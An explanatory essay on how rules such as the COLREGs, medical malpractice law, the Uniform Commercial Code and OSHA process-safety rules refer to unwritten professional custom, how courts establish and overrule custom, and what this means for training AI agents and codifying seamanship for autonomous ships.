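# Teaching AI agents the unwritten professional customs that rules refer to

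## What does it mean for a rule to refer to professional custom?

Professional customs are ways of acting that members of a trade follow and expect of one another, whether or not anyone has written them down. Ships' officers, doctors, engineers and merchants all have them, and a good deal of law depends on them. A regulator who cannot spell out how to anchor a ship or treat a fever in every case may require "good seamanship" or "accepted medical practice" and rely on the trade's customs to define what that means. Anyone subject to such a rule has to know the custom to obey it. People learn these customs in training and through years of work beside colleagues, but an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, has to learn them some other way.

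The rules of the road at sea show the difficulty. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, or COLREGs, apply to all vessels on the high seas and on the connected waters that seagoing ships can navigate. Many of the rules are fairly definite about who keeps clear of whom, but Rules 2(a) and 8(a) refer to professional custom. Under Rule 2(a), as printed in *Navigation Rules* (2026) from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, nothing in the rules excuses a vessel, her owner, her master or her crew from the consequences of failing to comply with the rules, or of neglecting a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the particular situation calls for. Rule 8(a) requires any manoeuvre to avoid a collision to be positive, where circumstances allow, and to be made "in ample time" and with "due regard to the observance of good seamanship".

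A reader can know every one of these words and still not know what to do. Suppose a cargo ship lies at anchor and the wind rises through the night. The COLREGs don't specify how much chain to let out or the wind speed at which to start the engine, yet under Rule 2(a) the officer on watch may have to answer for a collision if ordinary seamen would have taken either precaution. The rules also give no distance for "in ample time". Under Rule 8(b), a change of course should be large enough for the other vessel to notice by eye or by radar, but the rule gives no number of degrees. Rule 6, on safe speed, lists twelve factors for the officer to weigh, six of them only for vessels with working radar, but gives no speed in knots.

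A dictionary does not help much, because it defines seamanship as the skill of a good seaman. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Good Seamanship* (1937) started from that definition, then observed that many mariners used the rules for years without noticing that they contain a working definition of good seamanship as whatever precaution the ordinary practice of seamen requires. The English Court of Appeal, in *Evergreen v Nautical*, also treated "good seamanship" and "the ordinary practice of seamen" as equivalent. Each phrase is therefore defined by the other, and both refer to what seamen do.

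Obeying the explicit rules to the letter is not enough either. Under Rule 2(a) it is not a defence, and Rule 2(b) requires due regard to dangers that may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. The history helps explain this. According to Harley's *The Collision Regulations 1972*, the rules grew out of the customary practice of seafarers, and the first statutory regulations for British ships appeared only in 1846. The written rules cover part of that practice, and that part has grown. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) pointed out that the 1960 rules had nothing on speed in clear weather, apart from precautions that ordinary practice required. The 1972 revision turned that custom into an express duty to keep a safe speed at all times.

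### Binding words from outside the text

Through incorporation by reference, a rule makes something outside its own text binding. In US federal practice, the term has a narrower, technical sense that covers only publications. An official guide, *Incorporation by Reference*, explains that agencies use the technique mainly to make privately developed technical standards enforceable, and that the material then has the force of law as if the government had printed it in full. The lawyer Emily Bremer (2013), in *Incorporation by Reference*, gives the example of a toy-safety standard that a private standards body wrote and Congress made mandatory in 2008. She reports that a copy cost $71 in 2012.

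A static reference fixes the outside standard as it stood on one date, while a dynamic reference follows the standard as it changes. US agencies may use only static references for publications, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) limits an incorporation to the edition that the government approved and excludes future revisions. Other drafters can also use dynamic references, which Mahmuti (2017) calls "ambulatory" in *Standards as Elements of the Regulatory Regime*. Mahmuti recommends considering them where technology moves fast and a dated reference would soon be obsolete.

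Bremer defends the American prohibition on several grounds. People should be able to tell what the law is on a given day. An agency's judgment that one edition of a standard is in the public interest does not cover the next edition. If a private body could change a regulation by revising its own document, the agency would in effect have given that body its power to make law, and the public would lose its chance to comment. The drawback is that every update needs a new rulemaking. Bremer cites a complaint by OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, that the standards in its rules quickly go out of date and that employers then have trouble finding copies.

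A reference to custom is normally dynamic, because a custom has no editions. An 1895 navigation statute in the U.S. Code (1934) contains nearly the same clause as Rule 2(a). Its drafters knew nothing of radar or satellite positioning, but the clause now applies to officers who navigate with both. Bremer's worry about notice seems to apply even more strongly here, since nobody issues a new edition when seamen change their habits. The worry about delegation is perhaps weaker, because a custom changes only when a large part of the trade changes its practice, while a committee can rewrite a standard by a vote.

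### Four rules on land

A practitioner is negligent if they cause harm by falling below the standard of care, the level of conduct the law requires. Traditionally, doctors met that standard if they followed the profession's "accepted practice", but this is no longer the only test. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a law-school teaching resource, reports that in 2024 the American Law Institute finalised a restatement of US malpractice law that instead bases the standard on what a "reasonable physician" would do. Under that test, customary practice informs the answer but does not determine it.

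The US rule on prescribing controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, refers to professional custom, and violations can carry criminal penalties. Under the current text of 21 CFR 1306.04 (eCFR, *Purpose of issue of prescription*), a prescription is effective only if a practitioner issues it "for a legitimate medical purpose" while acting "in the usual course of his professional practice". The rule doesn't specify a dose or length of treatment. It also gives pharmacists a corresponding responsibility, so they need to know something of prescribers' customs. The Drug Enforcement Administration published a policy statement on how the requirement applies to the treatment of pain, noting that members of the public had shown considerable interest in the question (DEA 2006).

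The most careful definition comes from commercial law. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that US states enact, with variations, to govern sales and other dealings. In the New York State Senate's published version, a "usage of trade" is a practice or method of dealing that has "such regularity of observance in a place, vocation, or trade" that people are justified in expecting it in the transaction at hand. The Vermont Legislature has enacted the same definition. For example, an American builder who orders two-by-fours and receives boards measuring 1.5 by 3.5 inches has no ground for complaint, because everyone in the timber trade uses the name that way.

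The last of the four comes from chemical plants and refineries. Under the process-safety rule in the eCFR, an employer must document that equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". OSHA had first proposed that inspections follow applicable codes and standards, and gave examples. Companies objected that the codes were hard to collect, sometimes conflicted and were in some cases obsolete. One chemical firm added that published standards often represented the least that committee members could agree on. In its explanation of the final rule, OSHA (1992) replied that it had never meant to incorporate all those codes. It instead adopted the broader phrase that participants had suggested, which would also cover a company's own standards where appropriate.

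### What drafters gain and what they pay

The simplest reason for such wording is that nobody can foresee every case. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) writes of ship software that breaking a rule will always be the best course in some situations, and that designers cannot identify them all beforehand. The same is true of statutes. Another reason is expertise. LaTourrette (2022), in *Defining Recognized and Generally Accepted Good Engineering Practices for Process Safety Management*, interviewed people in the industry and found that even within a single plant, the relevant knowledge was spread across many specialists and sources. A regulator is unlikely to gather it any better from outside. Practice also changes, as the obsolete codes in OSHA's record show.

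Drafters give up some certainty when they refer to professional custom. LaTourrette describes the engineering phrase as a way to include hundreds of documents without naming each one, and understands OSHA to have originally meant the most current edition of whichever codes applied. That reading is hard to reconcile with OSHA's 1992 statement that it did not intend to incorporate them all, and industry and regulators have disagreed about the phrase ever since. For example, California's rule for refineries excludes employers' internal standards from the definition, while federal OSHA accepts them if they represent good practice.

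Even when a rule's meaning is settled, it may have more than one right answer. In *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement*, a memorandum on "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", Galassi (2016) told inspectors that an American and an international standard for installing pressure-relief valves had similar but not identical requirements, and that OSHA would accept either. But an employer who picked individual provisions from both might still go wrong, because standards bodies write their requirements as packages. The memorandum also treats the reference to custom as only partly dynamic. When a code becomes stricter but its new clauses are not expressly retroactive, employers need not upgrade existing equipment to match if they can show that it is safe.

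At sea, the uncertainty has lasted at least as long. Morita, Fujimoto and Fuchi (2013) concluded that Japan had no clear concept of the ordinary practice of seamen, even though accident inquiries were reporting more and more violations of it. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright doubts that redrafting could ever give the phrase a conclusive meaning. The firm also notes that courts decide what good seafaring was after a collision, with help from expert advisers, while developers of autonomous ships, which can perform some or all of their functions without human control, have to settle the ships' behaviour beforehand.

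### Usual, enforced and competent practice

"The custom of the trade" can mean different things. It can mean what practitioners usually do, which an observer could in principle count. It can mean what practitioners require of one another, so that someone who doesn't do it is reprimanded, loses reputation or finds that others refuse to work with them. Or it can mean what a competent practitioner ought to do, which is a judgment about good work and a standard that a whole trade may fail to meet.

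In a hypothetical but realistic case, fog is common on a coastal route, and most officers who meet it at night keep the ship at 18 knots, watch only the radar and let the master sleep. They see nothing wrong with the speed, but they do think an officer should call the master in fog. An officer caught failing to do so gets a reprimand, though on most nights nobody finds out. Small wooden boats also fish along the route, and the radar often misses them. Rule 6 lists this possibility among the factors for safe speed, and a competent officer who thought about it would slow to perhaps 10 knots. The usual practice is therefore 18 knots with the master asleep, the enforced practice is 18 knots with the master on the bridge, and the competent practice is about 10 knots.

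In ordinary conditions the three mostly coincide, so people get by with one word for them. The wording of a rule sometimes favours one. "Usual course" in the prescribing rule suggests frequency, though "legitimate" suggests something more. The commercial definition starts with regular observance and moves to justified expectation, which is closer to enforcement. "Reasonable physician" clearly refers to competence. OSHA's phrase contains both "generally accepted" and "good", and the combination has mattered in practice. Galassi records that the agency has at times found that provisions in published guidance no longer met the description. A design can also be good without being generally accepted. Some of the people LaTourrette interviewed were confident that their own designs were safer than accepted practice, but they had no way to prove it that they could trust a regulator to accept.

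Which of these meanings a court chooses determines what an AI agent has to learn. A developer who has only a record of what ships did has evidence of usual practice, but needs other evidence to find out whether anyone approved of it.

### Why some customs stay unwritten

Many customs are unwritten because everyone in the trade knows them or nobody has had time to write them down. Others are hard to write down because the people who follow them cannot fully describe what they are doing. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can recognise a friend's face among thousands without being able to explain how.

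Polanyi's earlier example of the bicycle is more instructive because it involves a rule that can be stated. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers into the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the path has to vary inversely with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. Something similar may be true of an experienced officer who sees that another ship is "not going to turn" and alters course early. The officer can give reasons if asked, but they may be incomplete, and a novice who applied them might not turn at the same moment.

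Asking practitioners for their rules and typing in the answers will therefore probably miss some of what they know. It may still be possible to write such a custom down, just as somebody worked out the formula for the bicycle.

### How a model learns

Machine learning offers a way around the problem because nobody has to state the rule. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, given the text so far. Developers train it on enormous amounts of writing. After each batch, a procedure slightly adjusts a very large number of values in the model, called parameters, to make the words that actually came next more probable. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to other software. The model receives a description of the situation and writes text specifying an action, the software carries out the action, and the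 result goes back to the model as more text. Other agents, including many that steer ships, use radar and position data and contain no language model, but the two ways of learning that follow also apply to them.

The first is learning from examples. The training data pair each situation, *s*, with the action, *a*, that a practitioner took, and training raises *p(a | s)*, the probability that the model assigns to that action in that situation. If 90 of 100 recorded officers held 18 knots in the fog and 10 slowed down, a model that has learned the data well will give 18 knots a probability of about 0.9, and it will also have learned not to wake the master.

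Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, does not require a record of what anyone did. The model tries actions, each attempt earns a number called the reward, and training makes actions with high rewards more probable. The reward might come from an experienced officer who rates the attempt, from a rubric (a list of criteria, usually written by experts) or from a simulator that counts near misses. What the model learns depends on what the reward measures. If it earns 1 for calling the master in fog and 0 for not calling, it will learn to call but will learn nothing about speed. To teach it to choose 10 knots, somebody has to build a simulator that includes wooden boats the radar cannot detect, or find a rater who thinks of them.

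Norton Rose Fulbright argues that autonomous ships will need machine learning because no one can list the exceptions in advance. The firm adds that machine learning works only with enough data, particularly from collisions and near misses. Good seamanship matters most in those cases, but an ordinary ship's records contain very few of them.

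## How do courts find out what the custom is, and when do they overrule it?

Most judges have never commanded a ship or treated a patient, so when a rule refers to a trade's custom, someone has to tell them what the custom is. Usually each side pays an expert witness to tell the court what practitioners do or accept, and the other side's lawyer cross-examines the expert. In ship collision cases, English admiralty judges sit with nautical assessors, who work for neither side and advise the judge on seamanship. The assessors are normally two senior mariners from Trinity House, the corporation that runs the lighthouses of England and Wales.

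Expert witnesses may favour whoever pays them, and they may also not know what the custom is. Peters, a law professor who advised the drafters of the new American restatement of malpractice law, observes in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* that medical experts often have no idea what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and no way of finding out. Peters cites a physician-lawyer who thought it would take a national survey. Patients also vary so much that in many cases there is no prevailing practice to report. Courts in many US states that officially define the standard of care by custom therefore let experts testify about competent practice instead. The experts can say whether the care was acceptable without mentioning what other doctors do.

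Assessors avoid the problem of partisanship, but the judge still depends on two people's experience. The judge sends them written questions, and the parties' lawyers can comment on the questions and then on the answers. In 2004 the Court of Appeal held that fairness required judges to show the lawyers the answers. The judge does not have to follow the assessors' advice. The judge also decides alone what the COLREGs mean, because that is a question of law.

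### The *Ever Smart* and the *Alexandra 1*

On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship *Ever Smart* was leaving the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates along a dredged channel a little under 370 metres wide. The loaded tanker *Alexandra 1* was waiting just outside the channel for the pilot who was about to leave *Ever Smart*. The sky was clear, and the ships were in sight of each other for 23 minutes before they collided at 23:42. The container ship was making 12.4 knots and the tanker 2.4.

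Both ships carried voyage data recorders, which store navigational data and conversations on the bridge, so the owners could agree on the ships' tracks before the trial. In *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd*, the trial judge, Teare (2017), heard no oral evidence and noted that the data showed both masters' accounts to be partly untrue. The court therefore knew what each ship had done almost to the minute, but deciding what each should have done was harder and took four hearings and eight assessors.

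The parties disputed whether the crossing rules, Rules 15 to 17 of the COLREGs, applied. When two power-driven vessels are crossing with a risk of collision, the vessel that has the other on her starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way, and the other must hold her course and speed. *Alexandra 1* had *Ever Smart* to starboard, so she should have kept clear if the rules applied. Her owners argued that the rules did not apply, because she was waiting to enter a narrow channel, which has its own rule, and because she was barely moving and had no steady course.

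Teare agreed on both points. Good seamanship therefore governed the tanker, and he asked his assessors whether it required her to stay a minimum distance from the buoys at the channel mouth while the other ship was still coming out. They advised that she could reasonably approach the buoys if she kept a good lookout and stayed close to her own side of the channel. Teare put 80% of the liability on *Ever Smart*, which had been on the wrong side of the channel, going too fast and keeping a very poor lookout. The tanker bore 20%, because her master had misunderstood a radio conversation and failed to turn towards the channel.

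The Court of Appeal, sitting with two new assessors, upheld the decision in 2018. It asked them what prudent mariners would do, by the ordinary practice of seamen, if an incoming ship had to cross to the far side of the channel before entering. The assessors described keeping a lookout, tracking by radar, making early radio contact and being ready to change speed, all without using the crossing rules. The judges concluded that ships could navigate safely there without those rules.

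The Supreme Court reversed both lower courts. According to Morley, in *The Ever Smart*, it was sitting with nautical assessors for the first time. In *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, Briggs and Hamblen (2021) wrote for all five judges that the crossing rules normally apply to two ships approaching each other on a steady compass bearing, even if neither is on a steady course. Their assessors had given the same opinion from the standpoint of seamanship. The tanker's owners had also argued that good seamanship would fill any gap the crossing rules left. The judges answered that obeying the rules is the first principle of good seamanship, and that two ships at risk of collision are safer if both know which must keep clear than if each takes "seamanlike but otherwise unspecified avoiding action". They kept an exception for a ship already lining up on her final approach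 to a channel.

They are right that custom has a limit. An officer can use good seamanship to judge what a careful person would do. But when two ships meet, the safe action for each depends on what the other is about to do, and a definite rule lets each officer predict the other's action.

The case then went back to the trial judge for a new division of liability. Teare (2022) described the need for a steady course as what had been the conventional wisdom, and put more specific questions to two more assessors. They advised that the tanker's officers should have recognised the danger 18 minutes before the collision and made a large turn to starboard, ideally at once and at the latest 15 minutes before the collision, to pass at least three cables (about 550 metres) away. They rejected the tanker owners' claim that a turn towards the channel four or five minutes before would have been enough.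 Teare accepted most of the advice, but after studying plots of hypothetical manoeuvres that the assessors had not seen, he moved the deadline to about 13 minutes before the collision.

In 2017 the two assessors had seen nothing wrong with approaching the buoys, but in 2022 the two who succeeded them wanted the tanker to stay away from the channel entrance. Teare acknowledged that the two sets of advice were hard to reconcile and said that neither pair had more authority than the other. He followed the later pair because his 2017 question had not mentioned the crossing rules. Anyone who collects expert judgments of good practice, for example to score an AI agent, faces the same difficulty, because experienced people can give different answers when the question assumes different rules.

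According to egalegal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd [2022] EWHC 206*, the final division was 70:30, still in the tanker's favour. The court had assessed the losses at about $9.3 million for *Alexandra 1* and $2.5 million for *Ever Smart*, so the change from 80:20 was worth about $1.2 million.

### A responsible body of opinion

In *Evergreen*, custom conflicted with a written rule. Doctors seldom have a written rule for the decision they face, and courts in medical cases usually have to decide whether following a custom is enough to clear a practitioner who has caused harm.

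The classic English answer comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure. His doctor had used no muscle relaxant and little physical restraint, and doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge directed the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men" in the field, even if others take the opposite view. The jury found for the hospital.

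A responsible body need not be a majority. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority* (1984), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a judge may not find a doctor negligent merely because the judge prefers the experts on the other side. Courts therefore accept that a medical question may have several proper answers, and do not rank them. Critics objected that this let the profession approve its own conduct, since a defendant might need only a few respectable colleagues who would have done the same.

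In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added a check by holding that a court may reject a body of expert opinion if it has no logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The case concerned a two-year-old boy with breathing trouble who suffered severe brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called her. She said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have. The boy's family still lost because the Lords thought the defence experts had met the test, and Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected judges would very seldom reject a competent expert's view.

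Courts do sometimes overrule a professional custom. One of Lord Browne-Wilkinson's examples was *Hucks v Cole* (1968), in which a doctor had not given penicillin to a new mother with an infected finger. Other doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the court found negligence because the risk, though small, was of grave harm, and the doctor could easily have avoided it.

### When a whole trade lags

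An American appeals court had already stated a broader version of this idea in 1932, in a case about tugs. In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver. Judge Learned Hand held that this made the tugs unseaworthy. He reasoned that prudence is usually the same as common practice, but that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment, and courts must in the end decide what is required. The same reasoning could one day apply to a profession that is slow to adopt AI.

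Hand had no settled custom to overrule, because some tug owners supplied receivers and others did not. He said the first group was right and the others too slack. But courts have applied his general statement to customs that nearly everyone followed. In ordinary US negligence cases, custom is now only evidence of reasonable care.

For most of the twentieth century, doctors were the main exception. The Supreme Court of Washington State refused to apply that exception in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling was 32 when her ophthalmologists diagnosed her glaucoma, and she had already lost most of her field of vision. They had been seeing her for nine years but had not measured her eye pressure for most of that time. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had glaucoma. The court quoted Hand and held the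 doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless and the damage was irreversible.

The court may have underestimated the burden of testing everyone. If the test wrongly flagged even 2% of healthy patients, it would send about 500 healthy patients for further examination for each true case. The evidence of custom may also have been wrong. Jerry Wiley, a law professor who surveyed ophthalmologists after the decision, reported in 1981 that many had already been testing younger patients. *Helling* is an awkward precedent for both sides of the argument because it shows why patients might need protection from a profession's habits and how easily a court can make mistakes about medicine when it overrules them.

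### The 2024 Restatement

The older argument for deferring to the medical profession had two main parts. The first was that jurors cannot judge medical technique. In 1937, Missouri's Supreme Court objected to letting jurors condemn a method that all the most skilful surgeons used. The second was that doctors, unlike most businesses, could be trusted to put safety ahead of profit. Arizona's Supreme Court gave this reason in 1985 to explain why doctors, but not car engineers, could set their own legal standard.

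Peters disputes both parts. Many doctors now have financial interests that conflict with their patients', and those who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order far more of the tests it provides than other doctors do. Good practice also spreads slowly. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict glucose control reduces the complications of diabetes, only a quarter of diabetic patients were getting the recommended number of annual tests. A custom-based standard protects doctors who haven't caught up with the evidence, and it puts doctors at legal risk if they act on the evidence before most of their colleagues do. University physicians have told Peters that it felt safer to do what most doctors did, even when those methods had been discredited.

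Peters reports that juries side with patients in only about half of the trials that independent medical reviewers think patients should win. In cases that the reviewers consider weak, juries disagree with them 10 to 20% of the time, while physician reviewers typically disagree with one another 25 to 30% of the time. These figures suggest that juries don't treat doctors unfairly. But they measure juries against physicians' opinions, so they are better evidence that jurors can choose between doctors' judgments than that jurors could do without them.

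The new restatement adopts roughly that system. Sections 5 and 6 set out the standard of care, and section 5(a) defines reasonable care by what is "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in comparable situations. Commentators often summarise this as a "reasonable physician" test, but the drafters avoided that phrase. Peters believes they feared it would leave jurors too free to create their own medical norms.

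The weight of custom was the most disputed point. An early draft treated custom as "at least presumptively establishing the standard of care". The strongest objections came from the patients' side, although Peters had expected defence lawyers to complain that the draft gave up too much. The drafters then removed the presumption. In the January 2024 compromise, the comments describe prevailing practice as usually competent and often a useful benchmark, but the final test is what other professionals regard as competent. A doctor whose care falls below that level cannot defend it by showing that many others do the same.

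Practice guidelines, which medical bodies write to summarise the evidence on a treatment, can help to show what counts as competent care. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) reports that the restatement embraces evidence-based guidelines but leaves open what to do about their uneven quality. Guidelines could matter a good deal, because studies that Peters cites found that nearly half of physicians do not follow them. In those cases a guideline may be the best evidence that usual practice differs from competent practice.

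None of this binds a court, because the American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its members approved the text at their 2024 annual meeting, but each state decides whether to follow it. Hall, one of the drafters, writes in *Adaptation of Tort Law to Modern Health Care Delivery* that restatements have very limited power to force the law to modernise, because they mainly synthesise existing doctrine. Aaron and colleagues expect states to adopt this one at different times and perhaps only in part, and they expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now. The change is also smaller than it looks, because Peters found that about 40% of states had already adopted reasonable-care language by 2000. Other states still held to custom, and as late as 2017 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a ruling that customary care need not be scientifically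 tested or proven effective.

Section 5 would probably not have helped Barbara Helling. The experts in her case agreed that ophthalmologists did not consider it incompetent to leave out the test, so her claim would have failed under the restatement's definition. Under section 5, doctors can no longer defend a habit that they themselves regard as bad, but a sincere mistake shared by the whole profession may still be a defense. Hand's rule would let a court correct that mistake, and so would *Bolitho* if the mistake was illogical enough.

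### Is there a custom to find?

All these doctrines assume that a court can discover what practitioners do or accept. Lisa Bernstein, a law professor at the University of Chicago, tested that assumption for commercial law, where the Uniform Commercial Code requires courts to read contracts in light of trade usage. Karl Llewellyn, the Code's chief drafter, originally wanted panels of merchants to decide such questions, rather like nautical assessors, but the final Code did not include them.

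Bernstein's *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999) examines how American trade associations in hay, grain, textiles and silk tried to write down their customs in the decades around 1900. Their debates showed that merchants disagreed widely about ordinary terms and practices, and the associations often had to choose a rule rather than record an existing one. Bernstein concludes that the uniform usages the Code presupposes may not consistently exist, even in fairly close-knit trades.

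Her later study, *Custom in the Courts* (2015), examined how litigants proved usages in cases under the Code. They seldom offered surveys, statistics or other objective evidence that a usage was regularly observed. Courts relied mostly on testimony, much of it from the parties or their employees, who had an obvious interest in the answer. A court's finding of a usage may therefore rest on little more than one merchant's account of how the trade works.

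Defenders of the Code have replied in different ways. Jody Kraus and Steven Walt, in *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (2000), argued that a lack of national customs does not rule out local ones, and that courts also make mistakes when they ignore usage and read contracts literally. Richard Craswell's *Do Trade Customs Exist?* (2000) questioned what Bernstein was looking for. Merchants may agree, case by case, on what is acceptable without sharing a rule they could write down, much as speakers of a language recognise a wrong sentence without knowing the grammar.

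Craswell's reply seems right about many customs, particularly the tacit ones, but it makes them harder to prove. If a custom exists only in practitioners' judgments of particular cases, a court needs a good sample of those judgments, and Bernstein found that courts rarely get one. Her court cases are themselves a biased sample, because people mostly litigate the usages they disagree about, not settled ones like the size of a two-by-four. Her findings are a good reason to distrust a single confident witness, but only weak evidence that trades have no customs.

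### A range with a floor

These doctrines give the developer of an AI agent a range of acceptable conduct to aim for, and the law does not demand the most popular choice within it. *Alexandra 1* could have turned 18 minutes before the collision or 14. A doctor in England may choose a treatment that only a responsible minority would give, and an agent that does the same has made no legal mistake. But the agent's choice must be coherent. If it takes the dose from one school of thought and the monitoring schedule from another, it may end up with a treatment that neither school accepts, much like the employer who picks provisions from two valve standards.

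The range of acceptable practice has a minimum standard, which practitioners cannot lower by all doing the same thing. Explicit rules are part of that minimum, as *Evergreen* established for ships. Under *Bolitho*, a practice must also make sense given its risks and benefits. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a cheap and available precaution may be compulsory before the trade has adopted it. Under the restatement, the minimum is what the profession itself considers competent, whatever its members usually do.

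Training an agent to repeat what practitioners most often did does not teach it the minimum that courts require. Where most practitioners act well, this does little harm, because the agent learns one acceptable option. But in the earlier example of the foggy coast, where 90 of 100 officers held 18 knots, the agent learns conduct that a court could condemn in all 90. To find that minimum, the developer needs other information, such as the written rules, what competent practitioners say about the habit, how much harm a precaution would prevent, and how burdensome it would be.

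The developer cannot simply aim for the highest possible standard either. Where courts still define the standard by custom, a doctor who departs from usual practice takes a legal risk even when the evidence favours the departure, and an agent's operator might face the same risk. Courts also rule only after the event. The 13-minute deadline for *Alexandra 1* was not fixed until seven years after the collision, so an agent in her position would have had to turn early enough to leave a margin.

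## Can a custom be written down as rules or measurements?

The most direct way to give an autonomous ship the custom of good seamanship is to write it down, either as instructions or as a formula that scores the ship's behavior. Engineers have tried both, and the first difficulty is that the rules use ordinary words without exact values. Rule 16 of the COLREGs requires a vessel that must keep out of another's way to take "early and substantial action", but a computer needs a definition of how early and how substantial.

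In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe (2019) asked whether the rules need numbers or whether "the ordinary practice of seamen" is specific enough. The main argument for numbers is that collision-avoidance software would be much easier to write if the rules gave distances in nautical miles, turns in degrees and times in minutes. Rule 2(b), for example, gives no distance at which an officer should depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, and Rule 19 sets special duties for restricted visibility without defining how poor the visibility must be.

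Porathe nevertheless opposes putting numbers in the rules. Rules with numbers would be very long and would still miss some situations, and the right numbers would change as ships and training change. The right numbers also depend on the place. Off Skagen, at the northern tip of Denmark, traffic can be so dense that giving way to one ship creates a conflict with the next. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, suggests passing two miles from other ships in the open sea and one mile in restricted waters, but only as a general guideline. Some places have customs that contradict the rules. An officer on a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark told Porathe that the crew kept out of the way of everything that moved, because the ferry was so fast and manoeuvrable.

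Porathe would keep the rules general and make the software precise. The software should also behave as a human officer would, because a computer that tracks distant ships might foresee a conflict hours ahead and turn when nobody on a nearby bridge could see why. According to Chang, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, agreed in 2021 that autonomous ships should comply with the existing COLREGs. But keeping the rules general only shifts the choice of numbers to engineers, who have to pick a distance if the treaty gives none.

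### Six masters and seven views

MAXCMAS, a £1.27 million British project that ran from 2015 to 2017, tried to turn the COLREGs and good seamanship into software. Rolls-Royce led it, and the partners included Warsash Maritime Academy, which trains ships' officers. *MAXCMAS Project* (Mediavilla Varas, Hirdaris and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team drew up more than 100 requirements.

The software first calculates the closest point of approach, where the distance between two ships will be smallest if neither changes course or speed. If that distance is too small, it checks whether the other ship is obeying the rules and classifies the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking. It then searches for a new path that satisfies the relevant rule, which the team wrote as mathematical inequalities, while keeping the path safe, smooth and short. If the other ship is breaking the rules, the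 software stops applying the encounter rules and avoids a collision however it can. The search is partly random, so the same situation can produce different paths.

A master mariner at Warsash had to explain the rules to programmers. *Codifying Good Seamanship into Machine Executable Rules* (Salter, 2018) describes dividing the view from the ship into coloured sectors, such as green for a vessel approaching from starboard, and drawing up tables of what to do in each case. Ranking the rules was harder because mariners viewed the priorities differently, and Salter titled the resulting table "Contentious Priority Table".

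Salter sent scenarios to several colleagues to settle what the software should do, then collated their replies and sent them back to the group to agree on a plan. The paper concludes that six masters given one scenario can produce seven views of what to do. The agreed plans were therefore partly negotiated, like the rules of the trade associations that Bernstein studied.

Salter's figures also show how much of "early" is custom. A ship can turn through 90° in about five times her own length, which a 215-metre bulk carrier at 16 knots covers in 2 minutes 10 seconds. Yet Salter thinks most officers on a ship of about 200 metres would alter course at least 12 minutes before the closest approach, partly because they can then use less rudder. Nobody could work out those extra ten minutes from the ship's turning circle. In one published trial, the team set the software's thresholds at 12 minutes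 and two miles. Salter reports that people in the simulator still tended to turn earlier than the software, but says a change of setting would fix this.

Warsash assessed the system in more than 300 encounters in its simulators, and the team also tested it on an unmanned vessel at sea. The Maritime Executive's *Autonomous Ships Can Use COLREGs Effectively* reports that project leader Eshan Rajabally of Rolls-Royce claimed collision avoidance "indistinguishable from good seafarer behavior". His evidence was that Warsash's instructors had assessed the software exactly as they would assess a person.

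The claim probably goes too far. Warsash was a partner in the project, people tended to turn earlier than the software, and the team counted a fault as a failure only if later trials did not correct it. But the trials are reasonable evidence that software built on written rules can handle ordinary encounters in a way that instructors accept. In 2017, the team still listed conflicting rules as future work. Solent University's *MAchine eXecutable Collision regulations for Marine Autonomous Systems* reports that by the end of the project, the system could also handle conflicting responsibilities between several vessels.

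### Marking a ship's track

Another approach is to score a ship's behaviour without changing its software. *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues, 2018) uses the recorded tracks of two vessels to calculate one score for safety and another for compliance with the COLREGs. For safety, an evaluator chooses four distances, which represent a collision, a near miss, the minimum acceptable gap and the preferred gap. In the basic version, the score rises from 0% at the collision distance to 100% at the preferred gap. The evaluator can also account for the directions the ships were pointing, because crossing close ahead of a ship is more dangerous than passing at the same distance behind it.

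The compliance score starts at 100% and falls with each fault. For the noticeable turn that Rule 8(b) requires, Woerner and colleagues took a figure from custom and the courts. Mariners usually expect at least 30°, and case law has asked for 35°. If a vessel that must give way turns by a smaller angle θ, the default penalty is:

penalty = 50% × (30° − θ) / 30°

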